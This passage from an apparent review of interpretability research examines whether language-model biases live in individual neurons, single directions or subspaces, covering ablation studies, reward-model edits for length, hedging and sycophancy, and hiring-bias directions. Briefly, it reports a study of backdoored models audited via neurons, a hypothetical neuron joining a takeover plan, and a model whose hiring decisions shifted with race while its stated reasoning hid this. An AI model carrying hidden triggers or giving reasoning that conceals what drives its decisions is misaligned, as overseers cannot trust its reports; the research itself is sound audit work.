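The gradient method found neurons that mattered more in all three models. In Llama, zeroing them removed 85% of the bias but also lowered accuracy on general questions by about a fifth. This loss of accuracy weakens the result, because a damaged model that guessed randomly between the two people would also have a bias score of zero. Olmo gives cleaner evidence of specificity, since its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but about three quarters of its bias remained. Neither model therefore shows a bias that depends almost entirely on a few neurons that do little else.

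*Fairness Pruning* works with far fewer neurons, between one and 40 at a time, out of the 131,072 in its main model, Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the bias scores for religion as percentages, where a positive score means a lean towards the stereotype. In the "clear" questions, the text states the answer.

| | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, unaltered | 5.33 | 3.74 |
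| 1 neuron at zero | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| 5 neurons at zero | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| 40 neurons at zero | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unaltered | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| 5 neurons at zero | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| 20 neurons at zero | 1.50 | −1.67 |

Removing five of the listed neurons from the smaller model lowered one score and raised the other, and removing 40 raised both. If these neurons simply stored the bias, removing more of them should have reduced it further. The list doesn't show whether each neuron raises or lowers the score, which could explain the result. Suppose one neuron raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 2, for a net bias of 1. Both would rank near the top of the list. Deleting the first changes the bias to −2, deleting the second raises it to 3, and deleting both removes it.

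The model's generated text showed the same thing. When Martra and colleagues zeroed the five neurons most responsive to race, one continuation about a police officer approaching a Black man changed from a threat to shoot him to a demand to search him, but a continuation about a Latino family now included neighbours who hated the family. Martra's team contrasts these results with earlier work by Voria and colleagues on BERT, an older kind of language model. Voria's team selected neurons by how strongly they pushed the model towards the stereotyped answer, found one to three per stereotype, and consistently weakened the stereotype by removing them.

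Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable parts of the model. In four experiments that zeroed either five or 20 neurons, Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49% of its scores on five ability tests. But deleting 20 of 131,072 neurons at random would probably do little harm too, so retained ability supports the conclusion only if bias also changes by a large and consistent amount. The largest improvement in the table came from zeroing 20 religion neurons in the 3B model, a case the ability tests did not cover. The study also reports no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much these scores change after any small disturbance.

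There is also some direct evidence that neurons selected for one bias are not specific to it. In Salamandra-2B, a model trained heavily on Spanish, zeroing five neurons selected for *age* moved the religion score on ambiguous Spanish questions from −9.72% to −14.81%. A negative score means that the answers lean against the stereotype, so zeroing these neurons made them lean further against it.

Removing a single neuron had even less effect. One neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B had the highest score for religion, 32% above the runner-up. Zeroing it left the overall bias scores almost unchanged and did not alter the model's continuations of five of the nine prompts. Martra and colleagues infer that the model is redundant and that other parts of it compensate. The neuron may instead respond to religion without affecting these answers much, and the experiment can't distinguish between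 these explanations.

### How many layers the neurons span

Which layers the neurons fall in depends on how they are ranked. When Martra and colleagues ranked neurons by either of the two factors in the product above, the top 50 were spread over 12 to 22 layers, depending on the model. When they ranked neurons by the product itself, which they used to choose the neurons to zero, the top 50 occupied 6 to 12 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B, 7 to 18 of the 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, and only 1 to 4 of the 24 in Salamandra. The last layer had the highest average score for every model, language and category. This may overstate its importance, because BiasScore is a raw difference, so a layer with generally larger activations will rank higher even if its relative response is the same.

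Gamboa and colleagues, whose score does not have this problem, also found most of Llama's bias neurons in the top two layers. Neurons linked to disability were an exception, with noticeable clusters in the first half of the network. Any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of their top 500 neurons. A model's "bias neurons" therefore change considerably with the language of the prompts, even when the bias and the method are the same.

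### Units that inform a probe but barely affect the model

In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) studied GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B using StereoSet, a collection of sentences in stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so 50 means no preference. D'Souza uses "neuron" for a single coordinate of a token embedding, an attention head's output or an MLP's output, not for a hidden unit of an MLP.

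In the first experiment, D'Souza divided each coordinate's activation on a stereotyped word in GPT-2 by its activation on an anti-stereotyped or unrelated word. Some ratios exceeded 700,000, but a near-zero denominator can produce a ratio that large. D'Souza then zeroed the 100 highest-ranked coordinates of each type, one at a time. The average effect on the likelihood of the stereotyped sentences was 0.03% or less, and 41% to 51% of the ablations made the stereotype more likely.

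In the second experiment, D'Souza trained a classifier on the attention heads' outputs to identify which of two sentences was stereotyped. It was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. Removing the roughly 5% of coordinates that contributed most to the classifier reduced its accuracy to chance. But zeroing the most influential coordinates, about 400 of them, inside the language models lowered the stereotype score only from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama. The models' preference for meaningful sentences over meaningless ones hardly changed.

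A few hundred coordinates were necessary for the classifier but nearly irrelevant to the model's preferences. D'Souza proposes that the stereotype lies along a direction supported by many more coordinates, and that later layers can recover it from the token embeddings. In GPT-2, a classifier could already identify stereotypes from those embeddings 73% of the time. This explanation is plausible, but D'Souza illustrates it with a small calculation and does not ablate such a direction. The classifier may also have learned to use information that the model does not use.

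### The dispute over neurons as a unit

Zeroing a neuron is a sensible test of an explanation only if a person can describe what the neuron does. For several years, most interpretability researchers doubted that this was usually possible. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition seemed to explain such *polysemantic* neurons. If so, zeroing a "religion neuron" might also remove part of something unrelated to religion.

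Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to build this case, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. He claims that the things that share a neuron are usually related, because a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this *recursive generalization*. On this view, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape shared by a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. A revision of 30 October, described in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

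Besides relabelling, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. He found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer, previously almost unreadable, were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If the smaller versions were relying more on superposition, we would expect more arbitrary mixtures instead.

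Cammarata's evidence on language models is less complete. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", since the two can mean different things. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as a single thing.

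Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this flexibility. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his view that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, that several of its examples still look polysemantic, and that it does not significantly change the overall picture. A sufficiently abstract label can indeed fit almost any collection of inputs.

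A second objection is that the apparent progress, from 1.7% to 90%, rests on a comparison that is not like-for-like, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. The 1.7% is the share of GPT-2 XL neurons that a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons. This is still a very large increase, although the standard for counting a neuron as understood may also have changed.

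### Measurements of what neurons do

Researchers can test whether a neuron's label is too loose by using it to make predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study that Cammarata co-wrote. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

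In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activations with values predicted from its description. If the description is accurate, this should undo the damage from deleting the neuron. The predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage, though only where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers also traced which other components drove each neuron and which used its output, and grouped these connections by function. Most neurons had a single function or one that greatly outweighed the others, though the researchers concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

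Strong activations account for most of the neurons' influence. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each run raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by only 2.9%. This supports using strong activations to describe a model in general, but it is weaker support for using them to explain a particular bias. A bias that shifts scores slightly could depend largely on the weak activations and hardly show up in an average over ordinary text.

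Other work from 2026 supports using MLP neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLPs' hidden layers, because she thinks the residual stream needs compression more and superposition in both places would create too much interference. She also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts yielded fewer active parts than there are MLP neurons. If she is right, D'Souza looked for bias neurons in the places where individual coordinates are least likely to be meaningful.

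Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one simple function when judged by its output, but its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, and an automated description of them does not mention "John".

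Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which answers another old objection, that the coordinates of one layer mean little in the next.

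Their result on facts matters most for explaining a bias. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so the knowledge was distributed rather than stored in a small set. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them.

### A bias spread over readable neurons

A bias could have the same structure, with several neurons that explain it only together. In the spread layer of the four-neuron example, deleting one neuron removes only a quarter of the bias. If that bias is a preference for long answers, one neuron might respond to numbered steps, one to worked examples, one to restatements of the question and one to closing summaries. No neuron would respond to length itself, but the four descriptions together would explain why long answers score well. They would also let a developer keep the preference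 for worked examples and remove the one for repetition. A single direction fitted to the total shift would measure the bias without separating these preferences.

To establish that a set of neurons jointly produces a bias, researchers would need to show that zeroing the whole set removes most of the bias, that zeroing any small subset of it does not, and that zeroing a random set of the same size has little effect. They would also need to test the descriptions of the neurons separately. One way, suggested by the replacement experiment of Tigges and colleagues, is to substitute activations predicted from the descriptions and check whether the bias returns.

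None of the three bias studies explains a bias by individual neurons with known meanings. Gamboa and colleagues and Martra and colleagues rank neurons by their connection to a bias but do not identify what each one represents. D'Souza's results are consistent with a distributed stereotype, but they do not specifically support an interpretable one. The closest parallel is the biographies experiment, in which dozens of mostly interpretable SAE features, rather than neurons, accounted for an artificial gender bias.

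Understanding each neuron separately might also not be enough to understand what they do together. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could take part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Similarly, a biased preference could appear only when two harmless-looking neurons are active at once, and descriptions of each neuron by itself would miss it.

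*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap, compares each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron before that training. Some of the models have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Shone and Dunlap argue that the further training reuses functions that neurons already had, and they report that neurons help an auditor discover the hidden behaviours. These acquired behaviours resemble a learned bias more than facts do, but the evidence does not fully explain a bias. An auditor can succeed by recognising a few of the responsible neurons, while a full explanation must show how much of the behaviour those neurons produce.

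## Explaining a bias by one direction in activation space

Researchers can find a direction for a bias using only examples with and without the biasing cue, whereas explaining the bias by features or neurons requires them to work out what each one represents. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of examples, and it usually involves every coordinate. If the model represents the bias along this direction, removing the direction from the activations should remove the bias and do little other damage.

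### Finding a direction and removing it

Fein and colleagues built a length direction from their maths problems by pairing each padded correct answer with the concise correct answer to the same problem. They ran both through a reward model and kept the final-layer activation at the last token. If $h_i^+$ are the activations for the $n_+$ padded answers and $h_j^-$ those for the $n_-$ concise ones, the direction is

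$$p = \frac{d}{\|d\|}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^- .$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, so the choice of examples determines what $p$ represents. Here both sets contain correct answers to the same problems, so $p$ should carry little information about topic or correctness.

Removing the direction uses the projection from the first section, now with a strength $\alpha$:

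$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component along $p$, and setting $\alpha = 0.5$ removes half of it. To remove several directions at once, the researchers make them perpendicular to one another and then subtract the component along each.

### What removal does to a linear reward

Substituting the edited activation, with $\alpha = 1$, into the reward $r = w \cdot h + b$ gives

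$$w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big) + b = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h + b .$$

Removing $p$ from every activation gives the same reward as leaving the activations alone and replacing $w$ with $w' = w - (w \cdot p)\,p$. The new weights are perpendicular to $p$, so moving an activation along $p$ no longer changes the reward. *BiasReducer* (2026) reduces biases such as those towards length, confidence and sycophancy by changing only $w$.

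For example, take two-dimensional activations with $w = (2, 1)$, $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0$. A concise answer has the activation $(5, 0)$ and a reward of 10. Padding moves the activation five units along $p$, to $(8, 4)$, and raises the reward to 20. Since $w \cdot p = 2$, removing the component of $w$ along $p$ gives the new weights $(2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. Both answers now get a reward of 4, so padding no longer raises the reward.

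The same edit can weaken a preference that developers want to keep. Suppose a correct answer differs from an incorrect one by $c = (1, 0)$. The edit lowers the correct answer's advantage from $w \cdot c = 2$ points to 0.8. The loss is $(w \cdot p)(p \cdot c)$, which is zero if the correctness direction is perpendicular to the length direction and grows as the two overlap.

The average reward gap between the padded and concise answers is $w \cdot d = \|d\|\,(w \cdot p)$ with the original weights and exactly zero with the new ones. The edit closes the average gap between any two sets of answers used to compute $p$, however many neurons or directions produced it. Closing that gap is therefore no evidence that the bias has only one dimension. Better evidence comes from testing the edit on new answers, especially of a different kind, and from checking what else it changed.

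There is a theoretical reason to expect linear edits to work well on reward models. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that if a linear layer can read a property from activations in every context, the relevant information must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. They also trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output layer on modular division. It reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The argument applies only to properties that a linear layer can decode, and the fixed subspace may have more than one dimension.

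### Length, uncertainty and position

Fein and colleagues tested linear edits on five reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The others are a Llama-based model from the research institute AllenAI and an older DeBERTa model. The table gives the percentage of maths problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

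| | Concise correct answer: before | After | Padded correct answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The same procedure reduced both DeBERTa's bias towards padded answers and the newer models' bias against them. AllenAI's gap between concise and padded answers shrank from 25.0 points to 6.4, while Skywork-Llama's shrank only from 7.5 to 5.5. DeBERTa lost its high score on padded answers because that score had come from length. Without the length direction, it did no better than chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers.

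The more demanding test was RewardBench2, a general benchmark that includes safety, reasoning and chat. In DeBERTa, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067, even though the direction came only from maths answers. This is good evidence that one direction accounts for most of DeBERTa's length bias.

In the other four models the correlation rose slightly, with the largest increase in AllenAI's, from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues interpret the increases as a sign that the edit undid a penalty on long answers, which fits the maths results. But these models' rewards already rose with length on this benchmark, and the correlation can't show whether the longer answers deserved higher rewards.

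The researchers also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same maths question, which is closer to how developers use reward models. They fitted the directions on separate questions. Within each question, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points, so removing the length bias did little to raise the accuracy of the better reward models.

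For uncertainty, the direction separates answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" from the same answers stated directly. Before the edit, hedging a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the edit, the reduction ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points across models.

The edited models were still sensitive to hedging. In Skywork-Llama, removing the general bias against it revealed a more useful preference that depended on the model's knowledge. On MMLU, a set of knowledge questions, the original model almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer, whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. After the edit, it preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly, but only 33.7% of the time when it did not.

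A related experiment shows that a direction can also carry useful information. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. They measured calibration as the correlation between this preference and the model's own accuracy on the question. They then removed directions for the confidence labels, varying the strength of the removal.

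| | Before | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |

Fully removing the confidence direction doubled the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B but eliminated most of it in the two Llama-based models, which had been better calibrated before. In those two models, the direction probably carried a legitimate signal as well as a bias.

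Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears among the options. For lettered options, Fein and colleagues removed a set of directions for the positions A to D. For options listed in a sentence, they removed a single direction separating "correct answer listed first" from "correct answer listed last". On maths questions, the gap in accuracy between these two positions fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points in DeBERTa, but only from 24.3 to 19.1 in Skywork-Llama and from 18.2 to 16.2 in AllenAI's model.

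These edits did little damage to general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% before editing, 70.1% after the uncertainty edit, and 69.3% after the length edit, the position edit or all three edits together. The paper's statistical test only rules out a loss of five points or more, which is about the spread among the five best models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The largest average drop was much smaller, at 0.8 points, although the length edit lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's model by 1.9 points.

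### Agreement with users

Fein and colleagues call length, uncertainty and position "low-complexity" biases because a simple linear edit reduces them. They call user agreement and sensitivity to model style "high-complexity" because these biases resist such edits. How a bias responds to an edit does not by itself establish how many directions the bias occupies.

For user agreement, the researchers built a direction from replies that accept the user's suggested answer and replies that give a different one. They measured both the harmful agreement with wrong suggestions described in the first section and a helpful kind, in which a model that would have ranked a wrong answer first favours the user's correct suggestion. The table gives percentages averaged over four sets of questions, with equal weight for each set.

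| | Agreement with wrong users: before | After | Agreement with right users: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |

Helpful agreement fell further than harmful agreement in every model. AllenAI's model lost most of its helpful agreement but almost none of its harmful agreement.

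Some loss of helpful agreement was unavoidable. A reward model that made no use of users' suggestions would rarely agree with a wrong one, but it would also not benefit from a correct one on questions it could not answer alone. Keeping that benefit would require some indication of when the user was right.

This trade-off shows that the direction is *entangled* with a useful signal, which can happen even when the bias lies along a single direction. Suppose that agreeing with any user moves the activation a distance $a$ along $p$, whether the user is right or wrong. The reward then rises by $a\,(w \cdot p)$ in both cases. Removing $p$ eliminates both increases, and no choice of $\alpha$ can remove one and keep the other, because helpful agreement and the bias use the same direction.

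Showing that the bias is spread over several directions would require other evidence, such as agreement persisting along other directions after the removal. The harmful agreement left in AllenAI's model could be a sign of this, but the edit may also have weakened the model's preference for correct answers. On maths questions, the model's harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Since the reward is linear, the removed component must have favoured the correct answer over the user's suggestion wherever the edit switched the model's preference from the correct answer to the suggestion.

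*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes genuine agreement from sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim even though it can produce the right answer. The direction that Fein and colleagues removed separates agreement from disagreement, so it was not built to distinguish these two kinds of agreement. Building a direction from the contrast between them might help.

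### The repeated-projection test

Fein and colleagues also investigated how many dimensions a bias occupies with a test that did not depend on changing the reward. They trained a linear classifier to separate two kinds of example using a reward model's final activations, removed the classifier's direction from the activations, and trained a second classifier on what was left. The second classifier should do no better than chance if all the linearly readable information lies along one direction, but should still do well if the information lies along several.

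The table gives the range across the five reward models. The score is AUC, the same measure as the detection score in *AxBench*, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Padded or concise answer | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Hedged or direct answer | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| One answer position or the others | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
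| Agreement with a wrong or a right user | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |
| Model style | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |

Uncertainty bias fits the one-direction account best. Length bias usually fits it too, but in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B its score was still 0.770 after one direction was removed. This is the highest second score in the table, so the clearest sign of several directions comes from length, a "low-complexity" bias.

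Unlike the other rows, the user-agreement row measures how well a classifier can separate agreement with wrong users from agreement with right ones, not agreement from disagreement. The low first scores mean that a linear classifier separates the two kinds of agreement poorly. Fein and colleagues suggest in one place that the two kinds share a direction and in another that the encoding is redundant or uses several pathways. The first interpretation fits the test better, and it would explain why the edit could not be selective. The test does not show how many directions the difference between agreement and disagreement occupies.

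Removing one direction also eliminates most of what a linear classifier can detect about model style, so the test does not show that style is spread over many linear directions. The remaining information may be nonlinear, or the first classifier may have captured only a little of it.

To measure sensitivity to style, the researchers asked how much more probable a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ was under one language model than under others. For model $m$, the score per byte of text is

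$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)},$$

and subtracting the median score of the other language models gives the relative score $\Delta s_m$. They then correlated $\Delta s_m$ with the reward for 4,800 responses, using ten language models.

The correlation averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, depending on the reward model, though some individual correlations were larger. All five reward models favoured text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, which correspond to at most about 14% of the variance in the ranking of rewards. Some of this preference may be legitimate, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could assign higher probabilities to better responses. The researchers argue that a single linear correction cannot work because style is entangled with content. Their evidence for this is the classifier test, whereas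 for user agreement it was a failed attempt to remove the corresponding direction from the reward.

### When optimisation finds another bias

A reward model can pass all these tests on a fixed set of answers and still cause problems when developers train a language model to maximise its reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama as the reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

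This experiment used an explicit length penalty, so it doesn't prove that removing a length direction would have the same effect. Lamparth and colleagues retested the direction-based edit by having five reward models choose the best of several answers, and it improved results for four of them. They did not measure whether the edit increased other biases, but their examples suggest why it might. In 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, replies that endorsed a poster whom other users had judged at fault were 124.5 characters shorter, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. When length and agreement are correlated like this, changing how a reward model treats one can change the incentive for the other.

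### Race and gender directions in hiring decisions

In a reward model, only one linear step follows the final activation. An edit to a chat model is harder to analyse because it usually comes earlier, and later layers process it nonlinearly. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested such an edit on models deciding which job applicants to interview.

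Researchers gave language models real IT résumés and changed only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two versions of the same résumés. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the gaps were small. The gaps grew when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. They reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the race gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

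The bias was also hard to detect from the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés reversed when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

To find the directions, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial decision scenarios instead of the résumés. At each layer, they averaged the activations for the two groups, took the difference and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, which stops coordinates with unusually variable values from dominating. They then scaled the result to a unit vector $u$. The edit sets every activation's component along $u$ to the same value:

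$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u .$$

Here $v$ is the original activation and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average components. If those averages are 10 and 12, the edit sets the component to 11 for both groups. Setting it to zero would also hide the difference, but zero would be far outside the usual range. In early experiments, zeroing it left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The choice of constant matters less in a reward model's final layer, where changing it shifts every reward equally and leaves the ranking intact.

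The researchers applied the edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every token. The remaining gaps in the four open-weight models were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumés contained no names and suggested race only through membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Morehouse or a mostly White university such as Emory. This suggests that the models represent race along similar directions whether they infer it from a name or a college.

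The cost varied between models. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and the average interview rate in the realistic setting, both in per cent.

| | MMLU: before | After | Interview rate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

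Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. Bias correction can hardly explain the whole 13.5-point increase in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point race gap by raising the interview rate of the less favoured half of applicants would increase the average rate by only 6 points, and closing a gender gap of the same size would add another 6. The edit probably also made this model more lenient in general. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

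The experiment provides good evidence that the biased decisions depended on information about race and gender along these directions. It is weaker evidence about how that information became a preference for some applicants, because an edit that hides an applicant's race from the whole network should prevent racial bias wherever the preference arises. The term "one direction" is also used loosely here, since each attribute has its own direction at every layer.

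### A political direction

A direction can be fitted to a numerical scale instead of two groups, which suits political views because they vary by degree. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three chat models to write statements from the perspectives of 552 American politicians. For each attention head, they used a linear model to predict the politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale based on voting records. For politicians not used in fitting, predictions from the best head in Llama-2-7b-chat had a rank correlation of 0.854 with their actual positions, and a nonlinear model did no better. Without further training, a combination of 32 heads also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with a correlation of 0.798.

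Kim and colleagues then steered the models along these directions while the models wrote about nine political issues. When they steered 64 to 96 heads at once, the correlation between steering strength and the text's political slant was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. The unsteered text leaned somewhat liberal, but steering alone cannot show that these directions cause that lean.

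Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, tried removing such a direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 18, the difference between mean activations on tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress separated the parties with an AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.945 for a direction trained as a classifier. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions, but it could also arise with only one. The mean difference ignores how much tweets vary for other reasons, such as topic, while training a classifier can find a direction less affected by that variation.

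Removing the trained direction had uneven results. The prompt "Bernie Sanders represents" now produced a neutral biographical description, but "Medicare for All would" still led to a conservative argument. Tam offers three explanations: the lean may come from the model's weights as a whole, partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or later layers may reconstruct the signal. Training a new classifier on the edited activations at layer 18 would help test the second explanation, and training one on activations from later layers would help test the third.

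## Explaining a bias by several directions at once

When removing one direction leaves part of a bias in place, as happened with the political lean, the rest may lie along other directions. Researchers then explain the bias by a subspace and have to work out how many dimensions it has. The number depends heavily on how they count, and a direction they count may not affect the model's output.

### Counting directions

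The count usually starts from matched pairs. For each input $x$, researchers run the model with and without the biasing cue and subtract one activation from the other:

$$\Delta h(x) = h(x_{\text{biased}}) - h(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these shifts vary most, then the direction perpendicular to it along which they vary most, and so on. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th direction, the first $k$ directions explain a share $(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k)/\sum_i \lambda_i$ of the total. One way to turn the shares into a single number is to ask how many directions it takes to explain 90%. Another is the *participation ratio*,

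$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which is 1 if one direction has all the variance and equals the number of dimensions if they all have the same amount.

*Principal angles* compare two subspaces, such as those of two biases. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and the columns of $V$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U^\top V$. For example, the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) have cosines of 1 and 0.6. Two biases occupying these planes would share one dimension and be about 53 degrees apart in the other.

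### A remainder that averages to zero

A two-dimensional example shows how a bias can survive the removal of its main direction. Suppose a judge model's score changes by $x + 3y$ when an activation moves by $(x, y)$. Suppose also that notes reporting praise from experts move the activation differently from notes reporting praise from customers.

| | Expert praise | Customer praise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
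| Shift | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| Change in score | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Change after removing the average shift's direction | 3 | −3 | 0 |

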